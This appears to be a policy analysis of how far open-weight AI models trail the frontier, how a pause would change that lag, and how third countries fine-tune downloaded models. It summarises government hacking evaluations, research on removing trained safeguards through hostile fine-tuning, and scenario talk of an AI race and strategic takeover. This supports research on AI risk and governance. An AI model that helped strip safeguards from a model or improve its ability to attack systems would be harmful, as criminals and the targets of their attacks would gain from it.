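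Dickson's date of February 2029 also requires the lag to stay at 12 months, which is a generous assumption about the followers. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), a correction of his 2019 argument, Kokotajlo pictures two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway. The distance between them grows, but the car that started three seconds later stays three seconds behind. The time gap stays constant because the cars are identical, whereas a minor laboratory lacks OpenBrain's resources. To stay 12 months behind, it would have to repeat OpenBrain's ten years of progress in a single year without OpenBrain's fifth of the world's AI compute. Kokotajlo's guess that a February 2027-level model might appear in 2028 implies a lag of 11 to 22 months, and the lag could be longer for later models.

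Kokotajlo's correction helps Dickson's argument, though. Kokotajlo realised that he had confused a lead in time with a lead in ideas. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, that research speeds up its rivals too, and the leader's advantage in time shrinks as everyone speeds up. Published weights add to this effect because any laboratory can use them in its own research. OpenBrain keeps its lead partly by keeping its best models and methods secret.

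### What a pause does to the lag

If the frontier stops instead, and the followers cover the remaining ground as fast as the frontier did, a pause of *P* months cuts a lag of *L* months to about *L* − *P* months. A 12-month lag shrinks to nine months after a three-month pause and to six after a six-month pause. A year's pause closes it, and in a longer one the followers can move ahead. If the frontier only slows to half speed, closing the 12-month lag takes 24 months.

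The slowdown sets OpenBrain back about three months, so an open developer 12 months behind it in October 2027 would still be about nine months behind in January. Dickson's argument about the longer wait is therefore weak against the slowdown as written, but much stronger against the AI Futures Project's later proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. Followers six to twelve months behind would catch up within the first year, so an agreement that long would have to restrain them too.

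These calculations assume that followers are independent and have their own ideas and enough compute. Followers that rely on distilling the leader's models or reading its papers would slow down when the leader did, so the lag would last longer.

They also assume that each follower can match the frontier's past speed. If OpenBrain stopped at the end of September 2027, a follower working at normal human speed would need ten years to make up a 12-month lag in algorithms. AI assistance would shorten that, but probably not to one year without OpenBrain's compute. A pause therefore keeps followers behind longest if it starts after the frontier has built a large lead, but by then the frontier's models are also more dangerous.

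Another commenter on Dickson's post feared that followers might not need large training runs. The commenter had been experimenting with mid-sized Qwen3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and was alarmed at how cheaply developers could train a model to reason through a problem in steps before answering. Other developers had copied this technique within a few months, sometimes for less than $5,000. The commenter called DeepScaleR, a model with only 1.8 billion weights, "hilariously awful" at everything except high-school mathematics, where a $4,500 fine-tune had made it competitive with frontier models.

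The commenter concluded that governments could probably prevent $30 billion training runs but would struggle to stop random researchers from doing $4,500 fine-tunes. The commenter also suspected that ever-larger training runs were bringing smaller gains, which another reader disputed about nine months later. The worry about cheap methods holds either way. If somebody found another cheap method during a pause, open models could gain months of progress in weeks, and the lag would close sooner than the formula predicts. DeepScaleR is only weak evidence that this could happen, since it improved in only one subject.

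### The November 2026 forecasts

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, thought for most of 2026 that progress was slower than the scenario had predicted. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they raised this to about 75% in July. At 65%, the progression from fully automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, instead of finishing within 2027. The frontier would then pull away from open models more slowly, and open models would matter for longer.

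On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply revised the team's forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, relying mainly on a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's model-based forecast, the most aggressive on the team, had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

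All six authors now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. A superhuman AI researcher is, roughly, an AI that a company would choose to do its research over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

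At twice the normal speed, a six-month lag equals at most one year of normal progress, and a 12-month lag at most two. Those gaps are too small to make open models irrelevant, so Kokotajlo's defence does not work yet. It could work within about a year if the forecast is right and nobody slows down, at least for contests of relative strength. In the scenario, the same milestone comes in August 2027, when a 12-month lag equals about six years of algorithmic progress.

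But Lifland and colleagues call for an urgent pause or a substantial slowing of frontier development, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. A pause now would stop frontier development while its lead over open models was still small. An independent open developer that was six months behind in December 2026 and not covered by the pause could catch up by about June 2027. Kokotajlo's reason for ignoring open models would therefore not apply to the pause he and his colleagues recommend.

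The update also warns that if American companies train a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and maybe even the weights. Stolen weights would cut China's lag to almost nothing, however fast the frontier was moving. With only the recipe, China would still need enough compute to train the model.

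## Kimi K3 and the distance between Chinese open models and the frontier

On July 16, 2026, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, and eleven days later it posted the weights on Hugging Face. Until then, American AI leaders had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 immediately beat two of the strongest American models in a test of front-end coding (building web pages and other interfaces). A week later, government testers found it far behind the best American models at hacking. How long American developers could slow down and still stay ahead depends on which result better describes the gap.

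### What it takes to run K3

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (weights). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes it as almost twice the size of DeepSeek V4, the leading Chinese release of the spring. The model handles text and images and can take in about a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, according to *Kimi K3*, the Moonshot AI page that accompanies the download.

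K3 is a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. Each token uses 16 of the model's 896 blocks, or experts, and 104 billion weights, less than 4% of the total. This keeps the computation modest, but the machine still has to hold every weight in memory because the next token may use other experts. Moonshot stores most weights in four bits, or half a byte, so the full set takes about 1.4 terabytes. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone require at least 18 of them, and the user's text takes additional memory. Eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips have about 2.3 terabytes between them, and the download page lists a Dell server with B300s as compatible.

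K3 is far too big for a laptop, but a company, a university or a well-funded criminal group could buy or rent a machine that runs it. Inspectors would have little chance of finding such a machine, because K3 needs a few dozen chips at most, compared with the roughly 400,000 that China might hide in *AI 2027*.

*Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) describes Kimi K3's licence as a modified version of the very permissive MIT licence, but Moonshot's page lists its own "Kimi K3 License". The terms matter to companies that want to use the model legally, but they would not stop anyone who meant to do harm.

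Scientific American reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. With the weights public, other companies could meet some of that demand using their own chips.

### Good at office work, poor at hacking

Moonshot AI acknowledges in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that K3 trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published at launch, scaling01 counted K3 ahead of Fable 5 on 12, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, and Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, on 30. Many of the differences are tiny. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests coding agents, K3 scores 88.3%, Fable 5 88.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 88.8%.

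Moonshot ran many of these tests itself, and some comparisons overstate K3's relative strength. Fable 5's safeguards send certain requests to a weaker model, which happened on 35% of its tasks in SWE-Marathon, a test of long coding jobs that K3 won by 42 to 35. But K3 also did well in independent testing. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that it came second only to Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work. Moonshot priced K3 in line with its performance rather than as a discount substitute.

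Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suspected "benchmaxxing", or tuning a model to well-known tests at some cost to its general ability. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic and so has a stake in the matter, but the government tests, published three days later, fit his suspicion.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly tested K3 on ExploitBench. The benchmark gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and measures how far it gets in turning each into a working attack. K3 scored 32%. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the top American models reached it on an average of 20 vulnerabilities.

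The institutes also had K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking a month earlier. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders, so real targets would be harder.

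For these tests, the evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. K3's safeguards were on but did not stop it from attempting attacks. Criminals would face the American models' safeguards, so K3 may be more useful to them despite its lower scores.

### The stronger successor

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 and posted its weights on November 4. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more post-training, the stage in which a developer trains an existing model further for particular kinds of work. It is the same size as K3, so anyone with the hardware for K3 can run it. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer version of the coding test, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% and just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

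The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines many benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the index at launch, behind only Opus 5.5 at 58. No open-weight model had come so close to the frontier on the index. Six weeks later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gave the model's score as 46 or 47, about 11 to 12 points behind the leaders. The model's weights had not changed, so either the index changed or one of the reports is wrong.

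K3.1 Pro is also much better at hacking. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it did about as well as Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, though neither model completed the hardest one. The export-control order of June 12 had covered Mythos 5, but less than five months later anyone in the world could download a model that performed comparably on these networks.

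### How many months behind

Analysts disagree about the lag partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from January to late May 2026, it found the last date when the frontier was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model, then averaged the lags. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis index in a similar way, but measured the lag only on the day of each release. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) also counted the days until open models reached earlier frontier scores.

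Governments have relied mainly on their own tests. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) compared its overall capability with the trend for American models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covered only hacking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data to compare the length of the tasks that models can complete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

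| Source | Month in 2026 | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December | K3.1 Pro, general score | 93 days |
| yaroslavvb | June | GLM-5.2, general index | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI | May | Best open model, general index | 4 months |
| Mozilla | September | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI | December | K3.1 Pro, hacking | about 5 months |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
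| Barry | October | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September | Furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall capability | about 8 months |

Commentators' estimates vary even more. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) quotes analysts who thought K3 could narrow the gap to "weeks", whereas Scott Alexander estimated about six months.

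The shortest lags come from general benchmarks on the day an open model is released. The lag then grows as frontier models improve, until the next open release. Epoch AI's average includes this waiting time. The longer estimates mostly come from narrower or less familiar tests, for which developers have had less reason to prepare. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers focus more on the public ones. For biological or cyber misuse, the relevant lag is in the dangerous skill itself, so five to seven months is a better guide than three.

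It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in July 2026, but in December it judged that the lag had stayed broadly the same. Epoch AI's average rose from 3 months for 2023–2025 to 4 months in 2026.

### How a 5% gap can be a five-month lag

Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K2.6, came out on April 20, 2026, and scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released three days later, scores 159.4. The gap of almost 8 points is nearly a quarter of the 33 points the frontier gained in the three years between GPT-4, which scored 126 in March 2023, and GPT-5.5 Pro. This comparison is more informative than the 5% difference between the two scores because the index does not start from zero. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already passed K2.6's level in November 2025, so K2.6 was at least five months behind the frontier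 at release.

A lag in months is roughly the gap in points divided by the number of points the frontier gains each month, but the same data can support a lag of four, six or about eight months, depending on the method. Epoch AI's average gap in 2026 is 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took eight and a half months to make that gain. Epoch AI's average lag is only four months because it counts an open model as having caught up if there is at least a 5% chance, given the uncertainty in the scores, that it is the better model. If Epoch AI required the open model to score higher, the lag would be six months.

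Percentages on a single benchmark can also mislead when scores approach the maximum. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, K3 gets 93.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 94.1% and the older GLM-5.2 91.2%, so hardly any questions are left to separate them. On CritPt, which uses research-level physics problems, the same three models score 23.4%, 32.3% and 20.9%, which puts K3 closer to GLM-5.2 than to the frontier. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so comparing all models on one fixed set is a mistake.

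Small differences in reliability also compound over long tasks. If one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 98%, and any mistake ruins the job, the first completes a 100-step task 37% of the time and the second 13%. The effect is usually weaker in practice because agents can often correct their mistakes, but it helps explain why open models look closer to the frontier on short questions than on simulated attacks. Mozilla found the best open model only three points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index in September, but estimated from METR's data that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long.

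### Models the public has not seen

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI notes that the leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so its estimate may understate the true gap. If an American company uses a model internally for three months before release, a six-month lag behind the released version means a nine-month lag behind the company. Chinese developers can hold models back too, but Moonshot published the weights of K3 and K3.1 Pro within two weeks of announcing each, so this is unlikely to matter much in its case.

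The shorter lag is how much warning defenders who can use only released models get of what criminals will soon be able to download. AISI describes this as preparation time. The longer lag matters more in a race to superintelligence, because a company can use its unreleased models to build the next ones. A slowdown could also widen the difference between the two lags if American companies stopped releasing models but kept using their already trained models internally.

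Past lags also cannot show how quickly followers will match a new breakthrough. When Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had recorded. In July it warned that open models might not repeat these jumps on the same schedule. K3.1 Pro's results suggest that Moonshot largely repeated them in about six months.

### Whether Chinese developers depend on American models

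How quickly followers would catch up during an American pause depends on how much they rely on American outputs, papers and chips.

The Decoder suggested that distillation, which US officials allege, might explain K3's uneven results. This is plausible because American companies block many requests for exploits, so a developer that collected their models' answers would get plenty of good code but few attacks to learn from. But CAISI and AISI did not test this explanation, and a company that trained its model heavily on coding and little on hacking would get the same pattern.

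The dates limit how much Moonshot could have learned from Fable 5 in making K3. Because of the June withdrawal, Fable 5 was available for only about 18 of the 37 days between its release and Moonshot's announcement of K3. Moonshot could have learned more from older American models, and it had longer to learn from Fable 5 before K3.1 Pro. Moonshot attributes K3.1 Pro's gains to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards the successful attempts. That method requires many chips and well-designed tasks, but it doesn't require a stronger model to copy. However, Moonshot would be unlikely to disclose distillation if it had used it.

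Epoch AI's estimates show that a follower can nearly match a leading model with much less training compute. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scores within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index. Moonshot trained it with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, over 11 times as much. The GPT-5 figure is speculative, but even a sizeable error would leave a large gap. A follower saves compute by knowing which approaches work, using newer methods and possibly copying the leader's outputs. Only some of these savings would continue if the leader stopped.

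Published research is the weakest of the three supposed dependencies, because Chinese companies publish a lot of it themselves. K3 combines Kimi Delta Attention, Moonshot's own method for relating distant parts of a text, with a version of a method that DeepSeek published in 2024. Moonshot says its design and training changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as Kimi K2. It also released three of its training tools with the weights, according to Lv. Chinese developers could keep learning from one another even if American developers published nothing. Their own models are also increasingly able to help with research. Late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work on making code run faster on its chips.

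The evidence of dependence on imported chips is stronger. Moonshot ran some of K3's tests on H20s, Nvidia chips made for China to satisfy earlier US export rules, instead of the standard H100s, according to footnotes on its page. That does not establish which chips trained K3, but the pause in subscriptions confirms that capacity was short. In late November, EconoTimes reported that American limits on computing could delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 from November into 2027 and stretch Moonshot's "release gap" from six months to 12 or longer.

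DeepSeek V4 is the best-known counterexample because it runs on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. China can therefore run a strong model without Nvidia chips, and export controls would not prevent that use. But this doesn't show that China could train the next model on Huawei chips, because training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data reliably for weeks, whereas a few dozen can run one. V4 Pro was also about eight months behind the frontier on CAISI's measure, so it doesn't show that a developer can keep up using domestic chips.

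### If American companies slowed down

If American companies paused, followers could keep distilling their released models, because those models would still answer questions. Distilling a model that is no longer improving can bring a follower most of the way to that model's level, but seldom far beyond it. A follower that relied on distillation would therefore keep closing in on the American models it had access to, and would slow down only when it had nothing left to copy. It could not distil models that American companies kept to themselves.

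China's chip shortage would last only as long as the export controls. A pause in American training would not reduce the number of chips in China, and if American companies with idle data centres bought fewer new chips, Nvidia would have more to sell elsewhere. If the controls held and halved the followers' speed, a six-month lag would take a year to close. The lag could close in six months if American negotiators traded the controls away for China's cooperation, unless the deal also limited what Chinese companies trained.

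Moonshot took 99 days to get from K3 to K3.1 Pro, a much better model, without training a new one from scratch, which suggests that followers would keep improving in the meantime. If American labs paused in late 2026, Chinese open models would most likely match the released American frontier within about a year, then advance more slowly, at a rate set by chips and Chinese labs' own research. Anyone with a suitable server could then use the most dangerous abilities of today's released models without the safeguards.

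A pause would also have to cover American companies that publish weights. Raschka put Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind the closed frontier on December 3, and EconoTimes says it had reached the level of Claude Fable 5. Even if every Chinese laboratory closed its weights, anyone who could download Ergo would still have access to a model at that level.

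## Fine-tuning and running downloaded models in third countries

In September 2025, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think. The model, which is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2, reasons through mathematics problems step by step. MBZUAI researchers made it by further training Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights that Alibaba had published. The United Arab Emirates would not be a party to a treaty between the United States and China, so K2 Think is a useful test of what a third country can do with somebody else's weights.

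### How MBZUAI made K2 Think

*K2-Think* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes two rounds of training. In the first, the model learned to imitate long worked solutions that other developers had distilled from an existing reasoning model and published as a dataset. Its scores rose fast during the first third of this training, and most then levelled off. In the second round, the team used reinforcement learning on nearly 92,000 problems whose answers a program could check. This improved the model's score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, by only 5%. The same method improved the original Qwen model's score by nearly 40%, but the score remained well below that of the model that had imitated solutions first.

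The team then improved the answers without changing the weights. A separate model writes a short plan for each question, K2 Think attempts the question three times, and another model compares the attempts and picks the best.

Reports of the computing power vary. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *K2 Think*, the developers used several thousand chips during the project and 200 to 300 in the final training run. Eric Xing, the university's president, told The National's *UAE's MBZUAI launches K2 Think* (2025), "You use 10,000 GPUs, I use 1,000". Neither account gives the length of the run, so the total compute is unknown. However, a well-funded university or company in many countries could assemble a few hundred chips.

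The table gives the percentage of questions each model got right in the university's own tests. The mathematics column averages four competitions, and Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard expert questions.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA Diamond) | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Think | 68.0 | 64.0 | 71.1 | 10.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b (open) | 67.2 | 74.5 | 77.0 | 18.6 |
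| DeepSeek V3.1 (open) | 64.4 | 66.6 | 79.5 | 8.4 |
| o3 (closed) | 68.7 | 73.3 | 81.3 | 22.3 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | 80.2 | 82.7 | 86.0 | 28.6 |

In mathematics, K2 Think scored just above OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has nearly four times as many weights, but 12 points below GPT-5, the frontier model of the time. K2 Think had the advantage of three attempts at each question and help from other models. Cheng and colleagues also give scores for the trained model on its own, which average 63.6 when weighted by the number of questions, below both gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V3.1. The training therefore brought a small model close to the best open models in mathematics, and the extra attempts put it ahead of them. In coding and science, K2 Think stayed well behind the frontier.

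MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) reported in January that the new version used the university's own 70-billion-parameter base model instead of Alibaba's. In September, MBZUAI (2026) released K2 Horizon, a family of six models with up to 375 billion parameters, and published the weights, code and training data of all six. Within a year, a third country had gone from adapting a Chinese model to publishing its own. Stopping Chinese releases would not affect these models, but Washington has some leverage because the institute that makes them has an office in Silicon Valley.

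### A regional language model and a $4,500 run

AI Singapore, a national research programme, used Alibaba's weights to build a version of Sea-Lion, the language model for Southeast Asia that it has been developing since 2023. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reported in November that the latest version had replaced Meta's model with Qwen3-32B, with technical support from Alibaba Cloud. Tan (2025), in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, put the budget of the wider programme, which includes a second model, at S$70 million.

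Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens. Sea-Lion's developers added about 100 billion tokens in Southeast Asian languages, less than 0.3% as many. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, the extra training took about 2 × 10²² FLOP, a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Qwen powers AI Singapore latest LLM* says the resulting model ranked first on a regional benchmark among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters. AI Singapore's newer *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* starts from Qwen3.6, so Sea-Lion gets better partly because Alibaba keeps publishing better models.

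DeepScaleR, the mathematics model that alarmed a commenter on Dickson's post, cost far less. Luo, Tan and colleagues started from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters that DeepSeek had already trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. They then used reinforcement learning on about 40,000 mathematics problems, which took 3,800 GPU-hours on Nvidia's older A100 chips and cost about $4,500. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 28.8% to 43.1%, three points above o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

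The competition has only 30 questions, so the gain amounts to about four more correct answers per attempt. The $4,500 also excludes what Alibaba and DeepSeek had already spent on the model. Still, no government could expect to notice a run this small. Even at the chips' full theoretical speed, it would have used less than 1/4,000 of GPT-4's training compute.

### Narrow and general gains

DeepScaleR improved most on the kind of problem it was trained on. Its training set included AIME problems from 1984 to 2023, and it gained 14 points on the 2024 competition. It gained 5, 4 and 7 points on three other sets of mathematics problems, MATH 500, Minerva Math and Olympiad Bench. These smaller gains are still real, but all four tests cover only mathematics.

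Some apparent gains may be narrower still. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) examined the training data of the open model Olmo 3 and found reworded versions of 78% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming benchmark. Ordinary filters miss these because they look for matching strings of words. A summary of the same research, *Soft contamination*, reports that training on such near-duplicates raised benchmark scores by up to 22 percentage points. Scores also rose on questions from the same benchmark that the model had never seen, but usually not on related benchmarks. Luo and colleagues checked their data for overlaps with the tests, but a model can still get better at AIME-style questions without getting much better at mathematics.

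According to MBZUAI, Artificial Analysis found that reinforcement learning raised K2 Think V2's score on a combination of many benchmarks by 4 points, a rare measurement of a general gain. Much of the gain came from fewer made-up answers, whose rate on one test fell from 89% to 52%, and from better use of long documents. These improvements are useful for a customer service bot or a ministry, but they would not bring a model of modest ability near the frontier.

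OpenAI has made the most determined public attempt to find out how far fine-tuning can push an open model. Before the company released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They simulated a skilled attacker who had OpenAI's best training methods and could spend at least a million dollars on chip time, but could not train such a model from scratch.

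The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lost on the others. On four outside tests from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 on average and beat DeepSeek's R1 by about 3 to 5 points. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, and it scored below o3 in hacking. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded that even this version did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means that a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

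The study supports the view that fine-tuning mainly brings targeted gains. Wallace and colleagues expected this because gpt-oss had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning on many subjects. They did not test self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, because the model was not close to a dangerous level and a little fine-tuning was unlikely to change that. That judgement was reasonable for gpt-oss, but it is not a safe assumption for an open model from late 2026. Someone who fine-tunes Kimi K3.1 Pro for hacking starts from a model that already performs about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on some simulated networks.

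None of these projects took an open model past the frontier in general capability. On individual tests, fine-tuned open models have passed leading closed ones by small margins, though the model DeepScaleR beat was a preview that OpenAI had already replaced with a stronger one. The strongest case is K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot brought close to the frontier by further training K3. Moonshot is a leading developer with far more chips than most users of its models, but K3's weights were public from July, so another organisation with enough compute and skill could have tried the same thing.

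At least one company already works this way. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Composer 2.5, a coding model that the American company Cursor released in May, starts from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. In March, Cursor initially described the previous version as an in-house model, but within 24 hours an outside developer identified Kimi's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. An inspector may have more trouble identifying a model's origin if its developer has tried to hide it.

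### What fine-tuners could do during a freeze

If governments stopped the training of new large models, third countries would no longer get better models for free, either to fine-tune or to imitate. Sea-Lion's developers switched to Qwen3.6 when Alibaba published it, and much of K2 Think's improvement came from imitation. Reinforcement learning could continue without a stronger model to imitate, but it works by rewarding successful attempts, so it is of little use on problems that the model never solves.

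Developers would still find methods that need less compute. Luo and colleagues estimated that copying DeepSeek's approach directly would have taken at least 70,000 A100 hours, even for their tiny model. They cut this by a factor of 18 by starting with a small model that had already learned from R1 and by training on short answers before allowing longer ones. Starting with short answers does not always work. When Cheng and colleagues tried it on K2 Think, the model's scores fell below their earlier level and did not recover. A freeze would give many teams time to learn which methods work on which models, and they could publish their results.

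They could also get more from a model without any training. The plans and extra attempts raised K2 Think's average mathematics score by 4.4 points. But when Wallace and colleagues had several copies of gpt-oss answer the same biology questions and took the most common answer, adding copies did not improve the result. Extra attempts help most where somebody can recognise a good answer, as in mathematics, or in hacking, where running an exploit shows whether it works.

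A freeze would most likely lead to a long series of better specialized models, fine-tuned from the open models available at the time. Fine-tuners would first use up the easy gains in coding, hacking, mathematics and particular languages, and each round would probably bring smaller gains than the last. Because the frontier would no longer be advancing, the fine-tuned models would probably surpass it on some tests.

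General ability would rise more slowly unless someone used much more compute. But no technical boundary separates a small fine-tune from the kind of post-training that produced K3.1 Pro. Both continue training existing weights, and they differ mostly in scale. A freeze that covered only training from scratch would therefore let the largest developers keep improving their existing models, so treaty drafters have good reason to limit further training as well.

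### Safeguards that survive further training

Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove the safeguards its developer trained into them. *Beyond the Binary* adds that users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model for something harmless, and that standard tests often miss the damage.

Safeguards can be uneven even in an unmodified model such as K2 Think. In the university's tests, it refused nearly all plainly harmful questions in several collections but scored only 0.47 out of 1 at resisting requests for help with cyberattacks. The second version refused 89.5% of requests to write exploits, which is better protection against casual users but does little against someone prepared to change the weights.

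A more promising approach is to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model. OpenAI tried a mild version with gpt-oss, cutting several biology-related datasets to about half their usual size in training. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training data had not been cut this way. The two did about equally well on biology tests, so halving those datasets had no visible effect.

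In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered much more strictly. A program flagged any training document that contained at least two listed terms, such as names for pathogens. In the strictest version, the researchers removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. In a gentler version, a small AI classifier checked some of the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the compute used to train the model.

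They then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. They measured dangerous knowledge safely by using multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The filtered models did much worse on these questions and just as well on unrelated ones. More importantly, the effect of filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood.

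Filtering is still far from enough to make a release safe. A model that never learned a fact can use it when a user or a search tool supplies it, and no defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood their strongest attacks. The 300 million tokens were only about 0.05% of the original training data, and a government laboratory could use much more. It is also hard to know how a model hundreds of times larger would respond. Larger models may be able to use the rest of their scientific knowledge to work out what the filter removed.

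Filtering is also poorly suited to preventing hacking. A developer can leave out texts on dangerous biological viruses and still sell an excellent coding assistant, but finding a vulnerability draws on the same knowledge of software as fixing it. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it can't change models that people have already downloaded, and other developers would have to choose to adopt it. MBZUAI publishes the training data for K2 Horizon, so outsiders can check it for material that a filter should have removed. They can't check Qwen or Kimi this way, because their developers publish the weights but not the data.

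### How far Chinese models have spread

Third countries have already adopted Chinese models in large numbers. South Korea has the clearest figures. Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* that the think tank Rockbridge Network Korea counted 1,845 models that Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. Developers built 49.3% of them on Chinese models, 35.9% on American ones and 14.9% on Korean ones. The Chinese share was 1.2% in 2023 and 22% in 2025. Nearly all the Chinese models they built on were versions of Qwen.

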